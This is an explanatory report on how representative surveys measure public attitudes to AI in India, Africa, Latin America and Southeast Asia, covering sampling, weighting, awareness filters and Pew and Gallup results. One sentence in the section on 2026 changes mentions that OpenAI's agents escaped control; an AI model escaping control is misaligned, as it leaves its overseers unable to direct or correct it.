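# What representative surveys show about public attitudes to AI outside Western countries

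## What makes a survey representative, and which ones ask about AI outside the West?

Surveys of public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) measure what people know about the technology, what they hope and fear from it, and whom they trust to control it. Researchers ran most of the early surveys in the United States and Europe. Since 2019, polling organizations have also asked people about AI in about a hundred other countries, many of them poor. The results are often taken to show that people outside the West are optimistic about AI while Westerners worry. How well the results support that view depends first on who had a chance to answer.

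"Outside the West" here means India, Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Most countries in this group are middle-income under the World Bank's classification by national income per person, though many in Africa are low-income. China, Japan and South Korea are included only for comparison.

### How pollsters draw a sample face to face

A survey is representative if its respondents resemble the population closely enough that their answers can be used to estimate everyone's. The standard method is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances can be unequal, because statisticians can correct for known differences.

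Many countries have no complete register of residents or addresses, so polling firms select people in stages. They start with the small areas used in the census, each with perhaps a hundred or two hundred households. Statisticians group these areas by region and by whether they are urban or rural, then draw some at random from each group, giving an area with twice as many households twice the chance. In the chosen areas, interviewers pick households either from a list they make on the spot or by a "random walk", calling at every fifth or tenth dwelling from a random starting point. They interview one adult in each household, chosen by a rule such as a random draw or whoever has the next birthday. Without such a rule, the sample would include too many people who are home during the day.

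Suppose a country has 10 million households, and the firm draws 100 areas and 10 households in each. An area with N households has a 100 × N / 10,000,000 chance of being drawn, and each household in it then has a 10 / N chance. N cancels when the two are multiplied, so every household in the country, in a village or in the capital, has the same 1 in 10,000 chance. An adult who lives alone has that chance too, but one who lives with three other adults has a quarter of it, 1 in 40,000.

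Weighting corrects for this by counting some respondents more than others, so that the sample matches the population on known traits. The person from the four-adult household counts four times as much as the person living alone. The statistician then compares the sample with the census. For example, if women are 50% of adults but only 40% of respondents, each woman counts 1.25 times (0.50 / 0.40) and each man 0.83 times (0.50 / 0.60).

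*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes how Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, weights the American part of its 25-country survey. Pew gives each respondent a base weight that reflects their chance of being recruited. It then adjusts the weights to match benchmarks for traits including age, education, religion and frequency of internet use, and trims the most extreme weights at both ends so that a few people do not dominate the result. Weighting can only use traits for which population figures exist. If the rural women who agree to an interview think differently about AI from those who refuse, weighting will not correct for the difference.

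### Coverage error and nonresponse

Coverage error arises when a survey has no way of selecting part of the population. It grows with the share of people left out and with how much their views differ from everyone else's. An online survey misses everyone who is offline, which was recently a very large group outside the West. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), 22% of people in low-income countries had used the internet in the previous 30 days. The share was 31% in Southern Asia, and 10% among Southern Asian women with no more than primary schooling. *Africa's digital divide is closing* (van Wyk-Khosa, Ndumbu and Krönke, 2025) found that 46% of adults across 39 African countries never used the internet, based on interviews from late 2021 to mid-2023. Use was rising quickly at the time, so the offline share has very probably shrunk since.

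Telephone surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree. In those 39 African countries, 18% of adults did not own a phone, although most of them lived with someone who did.

Nonresponse occurs when a selected person doesn't take part in a survey or a respondent doesn't answer a question. Pew puts the cumulative response rate for the March 2025 survey of its American panel at 3%, because it lost people at every stage. Of the people Pew approached, 11% answered the recruitment survey, and 73% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel. Of those who joined, 35% were still active in March 2025, and 89% of the active members sampled completed that month's survey. Face-to-face surveys in poorer countries usually get a larger share of people to take part, but more of those people leave questions unanswered. When Pew asked how the growing use of AI made people feel, 26% of Indians gave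 no answer, compared with 1% of Americans. If the Indians who didn't answer are mainly people who know little about AI, the published figures for India reflect the views of its better-informed public.

### Margin of error

Even a perfect probability sample differs from the population by chance. For a share p among n respondents, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(D × p(1 − p) / n)

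where D is the design effect, the factor by which a survey's actual design inflates the variance compared with a simple random draw from a complete list. With 1,000 interviews, an even split of opinion and D = 1, the margin is plus or minus 3.1 points. With D = 2, which is a reasonable guess for a face-to-face survey, it is plus or minus 4.4 points, as if the firm had interviewed only 500 people.

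The loss of precision comes mostly from interviewing neighbors. People in one village share a school, a phone mast and a radio station, so the tenth interview there adds less information than the first. If m is the number of interviews per area and r is the correlation between neighbors' answers, the design effect D is roughly 1 + (m − 1) × r. Ten interviews per area and a correlation of 0.11 give a design effect of about 2. Unequal weights increase it further. Knowledge of AI probably clusters by place, because it depends on schooling and connectivity.

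The margin of error on a difference between two countries is larger than the margin on either one. If both surveys have 1,000 interviews and a design effect of 2, the margin on the difference is about 6 points. A subgroup that makes up a fifth of such a sample, say young urban men, has a margin of nearly 10 points.

Published margins of error do not always include the design effect. Afrobarometer, an African survey network whose data van Wyk-Khosa and colleagues use, gives margins of plus or minus 3 points for samples of 1,200 and plus or minus 2 for samples of 2,400. The formula yields those figures when the design effect, D, is 1. With a design effect of 2, the margins would be 4 and 2.8 points. Pew's American margins do account for weighting. No published margin covers errors from a badly worded question or from people the survey could not reach.

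### The main survey series

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissions the World Risk Poll from Gallup, the American polling company. The 2021 round reached 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories, a little over 1,000 in each. Gallup normally interviews people aged 15 and over, by telephone where nearly everyone has one and face to face elsewhere. During the pandemic, it switched some face-to-face countries to telephone interviews. Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

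The 2021 survey had no awareness filter, a rule that limits attitude questions to people who say they have heard of AI. Interviewers recorded "no opinion" and "don't know" as answers, and together these made up 30% of the world total. Lloyd's Register Foundation itself warns that understanding of AI may vary widely among respondents. The survey also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so respondents could easily have pictured a robot when asked about AI.

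Gallup has since written new AI questions for its own World Poll, an annual survey that usually interviews about 1,000 people per country. The 2026 edition, a partnership with Microsoft, is to cover more than 140 countries, according to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Gallup first tested draft questions in 48 cognitive interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Local interviewers asked people how they understood each question and how they arrived at an answer. An abstract definition of AI confused participants, so the final one lists common uses, such as writing text or answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country. Unlike in the World Risk Poll, people who have not heard of AI skip the questions on use and attitudes.

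The interviews also changed how Gallup asks about feelings. The draft question made people choose between "more hopeful" and "more worried", and they resisted; one Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup now asks separate yes/no questions about each emotion. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists the module's five subjects as awareness, frequency of use, emotion, expected impact and trust, which covers only whether people rely on AI for accurate information. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) published the first results on September 22, 2026, covering 37 countries, about a quarter of the planned total. Any global figure from the module is provisional until the remaining countries' results arrive.

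Pew's Global Attitudes surveys reach fewer countries. Between January and April 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and surveyed two separate samples in the United States. It interviewed people face to face in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and by telephone in Japan and South Korea. Pew described AI as designed to learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, and asked whether respondents had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about it. It then asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Finally, it asked about their trust in their own country, the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI.

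Pew did not filter respondents by awareness of AI. In Kenya, 49% of adults had heard nothing about AI, yet only 10% gave no answer on how it made them feel. Many Kenyans were therefore reacting to a technology they had just learned about from the interviewer. Gallup's 2026 filter removes such people, so in countries with low awareness its results describe only informed adults, while Pew's describe all adults.

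In 2026 Pew extended the survey to 37 countries, which are not the same 37 as Gallup's. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports its AI results, which again cover awareness and concern and also take in jobs and economic inequality. Other releases from the same wave supply the design:

- Interviews ran from February 8 to May 13, 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026).
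- News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026) puts the sample at 42,151 adults in 36 countries. Baptist News Global's *Worldwide both Israel and Netanyahu are not liked* gives 44,657 for a different release, and names Bangladesh, Malaysia and Pakistan among the places surveyed. None of the three was in the 2025 AI survey.
- The methods note to Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* describes a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews. Those in India and Pakistan were face to face, according to Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* (2026).

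Afrobarometer's partners in each country interview 1,200 to 2,400 adults face to face, in the language the respondent chooses. Its ninth round, from late 2021 to mid-2023, consisted of 53,444 interviews in 39 countries. Van Wyk-Khosa and colleagues analyze questions about phones, computers, electricity and how often people use the internet, but none about AI. The answers are useful for studying AI attitudes because they show, country by country, whom an online survey would miss.

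Because the surveys ask different questions, the same person can give different answers. The Indian participant who felt 70% hopeful might have told the World Risk Poll's interviewers that AI would mostly help, told Pew's that they were equally excited and concerned, and said yes to both hope and worry in the 2026 module. Percentages from different series cannot be compared directly because they measure different things.

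The organizations also combine countries' results in different ways. Pew reports the median, the middle country's figure, so India counts no more than Greece. Afrobarometer averages its countries with equal weight, and Seychelles counts as much as Nigeria. The World Risk Poll weights its world totals by population, so China and India influence them heavily.

### Online panels and social media

Many widely quoted figures on AI optimism come from online panels, which are pools of internet users who signed up to answer surveys. The firm usually fills quotas for age, sex and region from the pool instead of selecting people at random. Ipsos (2026), in a poll for Google, interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in the autumn of 2025, about 1,000 in each. The World Poll interviews the same number per country, but the samples are not equivalent, because people who were offline or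 had never joined a panel could not be selected for the Ipsos poll. The usual margin-of-error formula also doesn't apply, because it requires known chances of selection. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a standard reference work that ranks Southeast Asian countries among the world's most optimistic about AI, relies partly on Ipsos data. The problem is how these panels recruit people, not that they interview them online. Pew also interviews most of its American respondents online, but it recruits them by drawing home addresses at random. Social media posts are even further from a representative sample. Nobody selects the people who post or asks them a common question, one person may post a hundred times, and the platform's ranking determines which posts an observer sees.

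### Countries that no probability survey on AI has reached

The World Risk Poll included the same AI question in 142 countries and territories in 2019 and 121 in 2021. Since 119 were in both rounds, it covered 144 in all. The United Nations has 193 member states, so around fifty have probably never had a national probability survey on AI. Most of these are small islands. Eritrea, Somalia, Equatorial Guinea and Cuba, where outside pollsters can do little or no work, also appear to be among them. The 2026 World Poll may shorten the list a little.

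Coverage is thin in many other countries. Pew's 2025 survey included three countries in Africa, three in Latin America and only one, Indonesia, in Southeast Asia. Surveys also leave out parts of the countries they cover, commonly war zones and remote districts. Gallup publishes a file listing these exclusions for each country in the World Poll, along with the sample size, languages, interview mode and margin of error.

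## How many people have heard of AI, and what do they take it to mean?

An opinion about AI is hard to interpret if the person giving it has no idea what AI is, and in 2025 a large share of adults outside the West had never heard of it. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) contains the full answers from all 25 countries surveyed. The table shows some of them, as percentages of all adults.

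| Country | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53 | 36 | 11 | 0 |
| France | 52 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Germany | 51 | 45 | 4 | 0 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 5 | 0 |
| South Africa | 30 | 31 | 34 | 6 |
| Argentina | 24 | 48 | 28 | 0 |
| Brazil | 22 | 47 | 30 | 1 |
| South Korea | 21 | 57 | 21 | 1 |
| Mexico | 19 | 53 | 27 | 1 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 36 | 43 | 3 |
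| Nigeria | 17 | 44 | 32 | 6 |
| India | 14 | 32 | 35 | 19 |
| Kenya | 12 | 36 | 49 | 4 |

Countries rank differently by the share of adults who have heard a lot about AI than by the share who have heard nothing. Among the middle-income countries in Pew's survey, South Africa had the largest share who had heard a lot, equal to Spain's, but a third of its adults had heard nothing. Mexico had a smaller share in both groups.

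India's rank is the least certain. BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds* puts the country last because 46% of Indians had heard at least a little about AI, compared with a median of 81%. But 19% of Indians gave no answer, far more than anywhere else. If all of them had heard of AI, awareness would be 65%. If they had heard of AI at the same rate as the Indians who answered, it would be 57%, about the same as Indonesia and ahead of Kenya on the same calculation. It seems likelier that most of those who didn't answer had not heard of AI, which would leave India and Kenya about level at the bottom.

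Another survey reportedly found that 37% of South Africans had never heard of AI, close to Pew's 34%, and that 36% knew very little about it. It is unclear who ran the survey or how they drew the sample, so it can't independently confirm Pew's figures, which are safer to use.

### What changed in 2026

Pew repeated the question in its 37-country survey in the spring of 2026, and Lippert describes awareness as growing. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the results, lists nine countries where more than half of adults had heard a lot about AI: Japan, Germany, France, Australia, Singapore, Sweden, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Italy. Only Japan, Germany and France had passed half in 2025, when the United Kingdom was at 41%. Hungary rose from 38% to 49%, Canada from 41% to 47%, and the United States from 47% to 48%. The margin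 of error on a difference between two surveys of 1,000 people is about 6 points, so the British and Hungarian increases are clearly larger than chance would explain, and the Canadian one is borderline.

All of these countries are high-income. If АПН's list of countries above half is complete, no middle-income country had reached that level by 2026, but the list doesn't show how fast awareness is rising in India, Kenya or Brazil. American data give a rough idea of the possible pace. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, the share of Americans who had heard a lot rose by 7 points a year, from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, and then leveled off. At that pace, India would have gone from 14% to about 21% in a year. This is only an illustration, since most Americans were already online when the rise began.

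In 2026 Pew dropped the short preamble that used to open its American question. If it did the same in other countries, some of the change since 2025 may come from the new wording. Pew also finished interviewing in mid-May, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped control (Horváth 2026, *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*). News on that scale may since have reached people who had heard little about AI.

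### Who has heard of AI

Awareness generally rises with national income. *AI awareness around the world* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) contrasts the United States, where gross domestic product is about $86,000 per person, with Kenya, where it is about $2,200. But in South Korea, which is also rich, only 21% of adults had heard a lot about AI, about the same as in Brazil. One possible reason is that South Koreans see more news about AI and so set a higher standard for "a lot" than Brazilians do.

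Within countries, internet use has the most consistent link with awareness of AI. In every country Pew surveyed, people who were online almost constantly were more likely to have heard a lot about AI than people who were online less. In Poland, the figures were 68% and 26%. Online samples will therefore tend to overstate how many people know about AI. Age matters too, and in Japan 77% of adults under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 39% of those aged 50 and over. But BOOM reports that only 19% of adults under 35 in India had heard a lot, so youth alone does little to close the gap with richer countries.

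In most countries, more educated people were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. In some, people with less education were also less likely to answer. Men reported more awareness than women in about half the countries, and the gap was particularly wide in Hungary (49% of men, 27% of women).

All these numbers are self-reported, and some people exaggerate what they know. *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of men claimed to know about an AI figure who did not exist. If men bluff more than women, the real gender gap in awareness is smaller than the published one. Claiming to recognize a name is easier than claiming to have heard a lot about a technology, so the rate of bluffing in Pew's survey could be much lower.

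### What people think AI is

People who say they have heard of AI may have different things in mind. In late 2025, Gallup held 48 test interviews with people in Britain, South Africa, India and Colombia. Interviewers began by asking participants what AI meant to them, without offering a definition or examples. Lau and Nugroho report that participants generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as the name for AI in general.

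This limits what we can conclude from the answers. Someone who says AI will help them is probably thinking of a program that writes letters or answers questions, not of software that decides whether they get a loan. Software that makes such decisions may affect people who have never used a chatbot.

Gallup then tried a definition saying that AI "enables computers or other devices to do things that usually require human thinking". It confused people in all four countries more than it helped them. Lau and Nugroho don't explain exactly why, but it's probably because people had to work out for themselves which tasks count. The definition could cover a pocket calculator, or a washing machine that senses the weight of its load. Gallup's replacement avoids this problem by listing uses such as writing text and creating images.

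A drawback of the replacement is that it focuses attention on chatbots and image generators. Pew's 2025 wording mentioned recognizing speech or pictures, which is closer to what AI was known for before ChatGPT. A person in Lagos who uses ChatGPT every day without thinking of it as AI could answer no to Pew and yes to Gallup. Gallup's awareness figures may therefore be higher than Pew's because of the wording alone.

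Some test participants had heard of AI but never used it, a group Gallup expects to be large in many countries. They knew less than users did, but many gave reasoned answers. One non-user in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Participants could also distinguish between issues that a single survey question would combine. A British participant worried little about their own prospects but more about jobs for people early in their careers, and an Indian participant thought AI was dangerous now but might improve. One South African called ChatGPT the fifteenth employee of his company and said in the same interview that it might kill us all.

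These interviews are good evidence that non-users can hold real views, but 48 people in four countries are too few to estimate how many do. Gallup plans to monitor how well non-users understand the questions before drawing firm conclusions. None of this applies to people who have never heard of AI, because they aren't asked the attitude questions in the finished questionnaire.

### What an awareness filter does to a percentage

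Skipping those people changes what a published percentage means. Suppose that 60% of a country's adults have heard of AI and 55% of those say they are hopeful about it. A headline would probably say that 55% are hopeful. As a share of all adults, the figure is

0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33

so 33% are known to be hopeful. Another 27% have heard of AI and are not hopeful, and nobody has asked the remaining 40%. If every one of them would turn out hopeful, the true share would be 73%, and if none would, it would be 33%. For a majority of all adults to be hopeful, 17 of those 40 points would have to come from people who had not heard of AI, or about 43% of that group.

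The same arithmetic applies to the first results of Gallup's 2026 survey. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 of 37 countries, a majority of adults who are aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives. These optimists are a majority of all adults only if their share of the aware group exceeds 50% divided by the awareness rate. At the awareness rates in Pew's 2025 survey, that threshold is 53% in the United States (95% aware), 72% in Brazil (69% aware), and 82% in Nigeria and South Africa (61% aware). In India and Kenya, fewer than half said they had heard of AI, so aware optimists could not have been a majority of all adults. Awareness has probably risen since, so the thresholds for 2026 should be lower.

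Asking only people who know about AI how they feel about it can also change which of two countries looks more hopeful. Suppose 95% of adults in a rich country know about AI, and 45% of those who do are hopeful. In a poor country, 48% know about it, and 60% of those who do are hopeful. The poor country looks more hopeful by 15 points, but as a share of all adults, 43% are known to be hopeful in the rich country and 29% in the poor one.

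Growing awareness can distort trends in a similar way. Suppose half of a country's adults have heard of AI, and 60% of them are hopeful about it. A few years later, another 20% of all adults have heard of it, and 40% of this new group are hopeful. The published figure, which covers only people who have heard of AI, falls from 60% to 54%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the hopeful share of all adults has grown from 30% to 38%.

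Leaving the filter out, as Pew does, creates a different problem. In Indonesia 54% of adults had heard of AI, but 95% gave an answer about how its growing use made them feel. So at least 41% of Indonesian adults described feelings about something they said they had not heard of. The minimum is 42% in Kenya, 29% in South Africa and 28% in India, where many people declined to answer. In Kenya this group gave nearly half of the opinions Pew recorded. Pollsters could avoid both problems by asking everyone the question and publishing separate results for people who have and have not heard of AI. Pew already has the data to do this.

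### Whether such opinions are stable

Survey researchers have argued for sixty years over whether answers like these reflect attitudes at all. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse concluded that many people without a real opinion pick an answer almost at random. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist. About a third offered a view, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

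Christopher Achen used the same interviews to argue, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), that vague questions caused much of the change Converse saw in people's answers. Once he corrected statistically for that error, Americans' underlying views looked far steadier. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), found that people who gave opinions on laws they could hardly have known about worked out what each law might do from its name, then answered in line with their general outlook.

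That second finding probably describes Kenyans or Indonesians who first hear of AI from the interviewer. When told that AI learns tasks people typically do, they may answer based on what they already think about machines, work or the government. Their answers reflect real attitudes but depend heavily on that one sentence, and a sentence about medical diagnosis might have produced different answers. A shared reaction to the wording does not cancel out across a thousand interviews, as random answers largely do.

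Pew's data suggest that people who know little about AI don't simply choose the middle answer. The share who said they were equally concerned and excited was 49% in Indonesia, 43% in Kenya and 39% in India, compared with 49% to 55% in Japan, Germany and France, where far more people know about AI. The Kenyan answers could still be unstable, because people can also choose "excited" or "concerned" on impulse.

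Pew's and Gallup's international surveys draw new respondents each year, so they can't show whether a person would answer the same way twice. Researchers could test this by asking a few hundred of Pew's Kenyan or Indonesian respondents the same question again a month later. If the people who had heard nothing about AI changed their answers much more often than the rest, analysts would have good reason to set those answers aside.

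## Are people outside the West more optimistic about AI?

Representative surveys only partly support the common claim that people in poorer countries look forward to AI while people in rich countries dread it. In most of the countries surveyed across India, Africa and Southeast Asia, people are less worried about AI than people in the rich English-speaking countries, but not much more excited about it. Latin Americans are about as worried as Europeans. The only survey series that covers many of the poorest countries found that people there were more afraid of AI than people in most of the world.

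The claim may come partly from an early Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories, conducted in late 2019 and early 2020. *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that majorities in most of the Asian publics surveyed called AI good for society. But most of those publics were in rich places, including Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The survey showed a difference between East and West, which is not the same as a difference between rich and poor countries.

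### Fear in the poorest regions

In the 2019 World Risk Poll, Latin America was the most fearful region, with 49% saying that AI would mostly harm people in their country. North America was close behind at 47%, according to an analysis of the same data by Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (2020). The two regions gave similar answers despite a large difference in income.

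By 2021 Eastern Africa was the most fearful region, with 51% of people there expecting mostly harm from AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* lists Eastern Africa, Northern Africa, Central and Western Africa, and Southern Asia as the four most worried regions. In all four, more people expected harm than help. Latin America had dropped out of the top four, perhaps because the 2021 poll covered fewer countries and used more telephone interviews, which tend to miss the poorest people. Eastern Asia was the most hopeful region, with 57% expecting mostly help and 13% mostly harm, or about 4.4 hopeful people for each fearful one. The ratio was 1.8 in Northern and Western Europe and 0.4 in Eastern Africa.

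Grouping countries by income gives a similar picture. The share of people expecting mostly harm from AI was 35% in low-income countries, 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 34% in the United States, where 32% expected mostly help. Eastern Asians and Northern and Western Europeans were more hopeful than Americans or people in these poorer countries.

An Ethiopian farmer who answered "mostly harm" in 2021, before ChatGPT, was probably thinking of robots rather than a program that answers questions. Lloyd's Register Foundation ran another round of its World Risk Poll in 2023, but the main reports covered disasters, waste and safety at work. The 2021 round therefore appears to be the last with regional results on this question, and it is unclear whether Eastern Africans still feel the same.

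### Lower concern, similar excitement

Pew's 2025 survey included no low-income country, so we can't use it to confirm or refute the results for the poorest places. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. "More excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

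The table shows the median percentage for each regional group of countries, calculated from Pew Research Center's full results. It leaves out Israel and Turkey, which fit none of the groups. The last column shows the concerned share after removing people who gave no answer.

| Group | More concerned | More excited | Equally both | No answer | More concerned, of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
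| US, Canada, UK, Australia | 47 | 12 | 42 | 1 | 47 |
| Continental Europe (9 countries) | 35 | 16 | 45 | 2 | 36 |
| Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 39 | 13 | 41 | 6 | 41 |
| Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | 30 | 18 | 42 | 10 | 33 |
| India, Indonesia | 26 | 15 | 44 | 16 | 30 |
| Japan, South Korea | 22 | 19 | 58 | 1 | 22 |

Excitement varies little between the groups, from 12% to 19%. Concern varies much more, but the differences are not mainly between rich and poor countries. Concern is much higher in the English-speaking countries than in the other groups, and lowest in a group of two rich Asian countries. Continental Europe is less concerned than Latin America, and close to the African group when people who gave no answer are excluded (36% in Europe and 33% in Africa).

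The median share of adults who are concerned is 39% across the 13 Western countries and 32% across a group of eight made up of India, Indonesia and the Latin American and African countries. The median share who are excited is 15% in both groups. The 7-point gap in concern is modest, and the four English-speaking countries account for much of it. Most of the regional groups contain only two or three countries, so adding one country could shift a group's median by several points.

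### Comparing the United States and India

People often compare the United States with India, which makes the optimism gap look much larger. Pew's 2025 results for the two countries were as follows.

| | US, all adults | India, all adults | US, those who answered | India, those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 50 | 19 | 51 | 26 |
| More excited | 10 | 16 | 10 | 22 |
| Equally both | 38 | 39 | 38 | 53 |
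| No answer | 1 | 26 | – | – |

The last column is each Indian figure divided by the 74% who answered, which gives 19 / 74 = 26% for concern. This assumes that the people who didn't answer would have split the same way as those who did.

The excited share minus the concerned share is −40 points in the United States and −3 in India. Lower concern accounts for 31 points of India's 37-point lead, and higher excitement for only 6. Among people who answered, lower concern contributes 25 points and higher excitement 12, so about two-thirds of the lead still comes from lower concern. Indians are more accurately described as unworried than enthusiastic, since only about one in five of those who answered was mainly excited.

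The finding that Indians are less concerned than Americans is firm. Even if every Indian who didn't answer had been mainly concerned, the Indian figure would be 45%, still below the American one. The Indian figure for excitement is much less certain, and could be anywhere from 16% to 42% depending on the views of the quarter who didn't answer.

Interview method may also explain some of the difference. Most Americans answer on a screen, while Pew's interviewers in India read the question aloud. In the American questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026), the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" varies from person to person, but "equally concerned and excited" always comes last. People tend to favor the last option when they hear a list and the first options when they read one. If Pew keeps the same order abroad, this would lead more people to choose "equally" in countries with face-to-face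 interviews and fewer to choose it in the United States. The American questionnaire also has no "don't know" option, so an unsure American has to pick a feeling or skip the question, while an unsure Indian can tell the interviewer. These effects could account for a few points of the 31-point difference in concern, but neither could plausibly produce all of it.

### The September 2026 headlines

In September 2026, the two largest polling organizations in this field published results that seemed to contradict each other. Pew released its results on September 17 under a headline about job losses. On September 22, Gallup reported in its summary that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries.

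In 2026, Pew found that a median of 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The 2025 medians were 34% and 42%, but they aren't comparable because Pew added a dozen countries in 2026. Concern was again especially widespread in high-income countries, a finding to which Lippert devotes a chapter. According to АПН, concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%). Brazil was again the exception among middle-income countries.

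News reports differ on which countries had more excited than concerned people. TechSpot names only Israel. АПН lists Israel, Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh, and gives the percentage who were excited in each. АПН's list is probably right, at least as a comparison of the raw percentages, because Israel and South Korea also had more excited than concerned people in 2025. TechSpot may have left out countries where the difference was too small to be sure of. In any case, at most five of the 37 countries leaned toward excitement, and such a lean can mean little. In Bangladesh, only 10% were mainly excited and fewer than that were mainly concerned, so at least 80% felt both equally or gave no answer.

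Chalfant reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. In 25 countries, most adults aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities expected it to benefit their country in only 18.

### Why Pew and Gallup got opposite results

Pew's and Gallup's headlines conflicted partly because Pew's was about jobs and Gallup's was about feelings. People who expect AI to destroy jobs can still enjoy using it. But the two organizations' questions about feelings also gave opposite results, mainly because of the question format.

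Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern, while Gallup asks about each emotion separately. Suppose 100 adults in a country have all heard of AI, and 15 feel only hopeful, 10 feel only worried, 65 feel both, and 10 feel neither. On Gallup's kind of question, 80 would say they are hopeful and 75 would say they are worried, so the country would count as positive.

Now suppose Pew asks the same people. Of the 65 with mixed feelings, 40 say the two are equal, 20 are more concerned, and 5 are more excited. Adding the people who feel only one emotion gives 30 more concerned and 20 more excited, so the country counts as worried even though nobody's views have changed. Gallup's format counts how many people feel any hope, while Pew's compares how strong each person's hope and worry are. The results differ when hope is common but mild and worry is a little less common but stronger.

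Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), based on online panels, finds that people often feel both excited and nervous about AI.

Gallup's awareness filter skips people who have heard nothing about AI, which may also raise the positive share, especially where awareness is low. In many countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, for example, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of people who had heard a little. People who have heard nothing may be less excited still. The surveys also cover different countries, and Gallup's first 37 include Egypt, Malta and Ireland. Counting countries treats a one-point lead the same as a forty-point lead.

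Gallup called the pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry, and that this worry seems to be uniquely Western. But positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in all six countries, which is possible because Gallup lets people report both.

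Pew's data don't support the claim that worry about AI is "uniquely Western". Brazilians are as concerned as Americans, while Germans (29% in 2025) and Swedes (31%) are less concerned than Mexicans (35%). Diego-Rosell said he had not yet seen results for Germany or France. English is an official language in five of the six countries he named, so the worry may be more characteristic of English-speaking countries than of the West as a whole.

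Unlike the other two questions, the World Risk Poll's asks for a prediction about the country rather than a feeling. People in Gallup's survey were less hopeful about their country than about their own lives, so the World Risk Poll's wording probably draws more pessimistic answers.

### Acquiescence

Another wording effect, acquiescence, is the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser demonstrated it in the United States, where about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 57% of a similar group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. The statements contradict each other, so some people must have agreed out of habit. Krosnick and Presser's review *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010) puts the typical effect at around 10 percentage points.

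Some people agree with survey statements regardless of content because they want to be polite to the interviewer. Others do so because they find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false, and stop there. People with less schooling do this more often, and the habit varies between countries. Anne-Wil Harzing's *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (2006) compared students in 26 countries and found more agreement in Spanish-speaking countries and a preference for middle answers among Japanese and Chinese students. This preference may partly explain why 55% of Japanese and 61% of South Koreans told Pew they were equally excited and concerned about AI.

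Agree/disagree questions about AI usually contain a statement such as "AI makes me excited". Let p be the share of people who really are excited, and a the share who agree with anything. The published figure is then

a + (1 − a) × p

Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries really agree with a positive statement about AI. If 5% of people in the first country agree with any statement they are given, the survey will show 43% agreement there. If 25% do so in the second, it will show 55%. The second country will seem 12 points more enthusiastic even though real opinion is the same. The same habit would also inflate agreement with "AI makes me nervous", but readers won't see this if a headline quotes only the positive statement.

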